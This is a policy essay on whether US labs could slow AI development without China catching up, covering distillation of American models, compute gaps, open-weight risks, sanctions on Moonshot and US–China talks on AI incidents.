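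ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* summarises the most useful estimate of this share, which comes from the think tank IFP. IFP calculates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. In this example, a follower whose lag shrinks from 13 months to 6.5 gets the same result as one that copies half its progress. ChinaTalk suspects that copying has a larger effect, because followers also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, hear about research and sometimes steal secrets.

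The estimate is uncertain, since it assumes that compute largely determines capability and relies on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. If Chinese engineers are better at using scarce chips, some of what looks like copying is their own work, and slowing down would be riskier. The share due to copying could also change, because a lab with less to copy might put more people and chips into original research. But copying can't take a lab past the one it copies, so the last part of the gap should be harder to close.

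The American labs' new defences against distillation could help show how much of Chinese progress comes from copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If copying supplies half of Chinese progress, Chinese labs should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. But the new American rule on overseas data centres may also slow them down, so a wider gap would not by itself show how much copying had helped.

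Comparing progress in mathematics and coding could help separate the effect of the defences from that of a chip shortage. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematics better than its coding, because customers still see the code it writes and the tools it uses. A chip shortage should slow progress in both. If Chinese models fall behind in mathematics but keep up in coding, the defences are probably responsible. A lab could also train two copies of a model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, but it would have to be willing to publish the result.

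ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American labs kept developing at full speed but held each model back for an extra six months of safety testing. Chinese labs would wait about six months longer for new American models to learn from, so the true gap would probably stay the same or widen. Outsiders might think it had shrunk, because they can test only released models.

### When AI speeds up AI research

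The compute gap may matter more as AI does more of the research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute.

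On those figures, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack concludes that the US can slow down without falling behind China. His argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips in one project while American labs stay separate, and he considers both objections.

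*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the belief that once AI does most AI research, the leader will keep pulling further ahead, so even a small lead becomes permanent. If a leader that is six months ahead doubles its speed while a follower working independently doesn't, the gap after six months equals 12 months of work at the old pace. If half the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, the follower speeds up too, and the gap grows only to nine months. The leader could limit copying by keeping its best research models private.

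A growing lead would give the leader more room to slow down, but it would also make slowing down less tempting, because a lab that expects a permanent advantage has the most to gain from being first. Amodei's speed limits are meant for this stage, but the US would struggle to extend them to China. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles under the arms-control agreements he takes as a model, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

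### Whose race is it?

The closest competition at the frontier is between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto thinks the other companies will struggle to catch these two. Even if every Chinese lab closed, Anthropic would risk losing customers to OpenAI by slowing down alone, which is why Amodei wants companies in democracies to coordinate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to improve its safety practices pushes others to race as well.

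American companies have also gained from talk of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the data-analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Scale, which prepares training data, got a $249 million defence deal in 2022. These gains are a reason to check the companies' warnings, though the warnings may still be true.

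OpenAI has shown that a leading lab can stop for a while. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed it by weeks to months in 2026, according to Parrack, and no Chinese company overtook it. Most safety proposals would cause much less delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. That estimate doesn't cover a long unilateral pause, which few people propose.

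The case for a real race starts with Chinese companies' ambitions. Liang Wenfeng wants DeepSeek to reach AGI, Moonshot's founder wants to overtake Anthropic, and Alibaba's chief executive wants superintelligence. Moonshot sharply narrowed the gap with Western labs in one release, Kimi K3. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in compute. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against Amodei's plan.

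Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an AGI race is under way. They define racing as making speed towards AGI the main aim of AI development, and Beijing's policies don't fit that definition. But Chinese labs wouldn't need a national AGI programme to overtake American companies that had stopped. Rivalry among the American companies explains most of their hurry, while Chinese competition limits how long they could all slow down together. It seems they could do so for several months without being overtaken, but a slowdown of several years would probably need China's cooperation or much tighter limits on its labs.

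### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights create a problem even if Chinese labs never take the lead, because nobody can withdraw them once they are public, and users can train a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards.

Suppose an American lab develops a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and restricts it to trusted customers. If a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model six months later, the restrictions have protected everyone else for only six months. If the American lab had stopped all development after building its model, a Chinese lab that got half its progress from copying would have needed 12 months to match it instead of six, giving the world six more months to prepare.

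Amodei thought a swarm capable of taking over the internet might be possible six to 12 months after his September essay. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between July 2027 and April 2028. That assumes he is right about the danger and that a Chinese company would publish such a model. Alibaba now keeps its best model closed, and Beijing's draft export rules could delay others. The largest open models need dozens of linked chips, which means far fewer people can run them than download them.

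Defenders have to use the time before an open model catches up to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes the outlet's technology editor, who said you "can't stop software at the border" and recommended stronger defences. Defenders would need these anyway, because Meta and Nvidia publish open models too.

### Sanctions and blacklists

Washington has mostly responded by trying to slow Chinese labs down. Its strongest threat is the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. In June, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House had held off on listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi Jinping.

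The threats became more specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop the model. According to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, he also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Bessent then warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or the Entity List. Singh reported in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that the Commerce Department had begun investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels.

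Moonshot replied that its gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. The accusation and the denial could both be partly true, because Fable 5 was only 37 days old when Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but could hardly have relied on them to design and train the whole model. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis, and threatened countermeasures.

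Restrictions on computing may slow Moonshot more than the accusations do. The Business Times reports that the company expects delays if it loses its overseas chips. If Moonshot's research ran at half speed, it wouldn't gain on an American lab that had also slowed to half speed. This is the best argument for Amodei's combination of chip controls and pacing. The risk, as Qian fears, is that the US enlarges its lead and then doesn't use it to slow down. Sanctions may also convince Beijing that being behind is too dangerous, which would raise *e* in the race model.

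### Talks with Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean the governments are negotiating about ASI. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording and that all sides could discuss the technology further and look for consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

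The two governments planned another exchange in November. Early that month, Bessent said they had established the dialogue and that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of the technology. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as saying that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He didn't mention any limit on the speed of development.

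Specialists told VOA that a channel for sharing warnings about AI incidents was more realistic than a broad agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on what was serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A working channel could build some trust, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other's labs were advancing.

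Chinese reactions to the idea of pacing have been hostile or absent. Global Times, in a passage that Alberto quotes, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". That is an unfair description of his safety concerns, but Amodei does want China to cooperate on safety while the US keeps restricting its access to chips, which can easily look to Beijing like a request to stay behind.

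Chinese officials are more willing to discuss AI safety than how fast to develop it. Xi spoke in July about losing control of AI, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced some of their models' hacking abilities. But the leaders who publicly backed Amodei within days all run Western labs (OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind). Liang reportedly didn't mention the dangers of AGI to his investors, and he has less reason than Amodei to call for a slowdown because DeepSeek is still trying to catch up.
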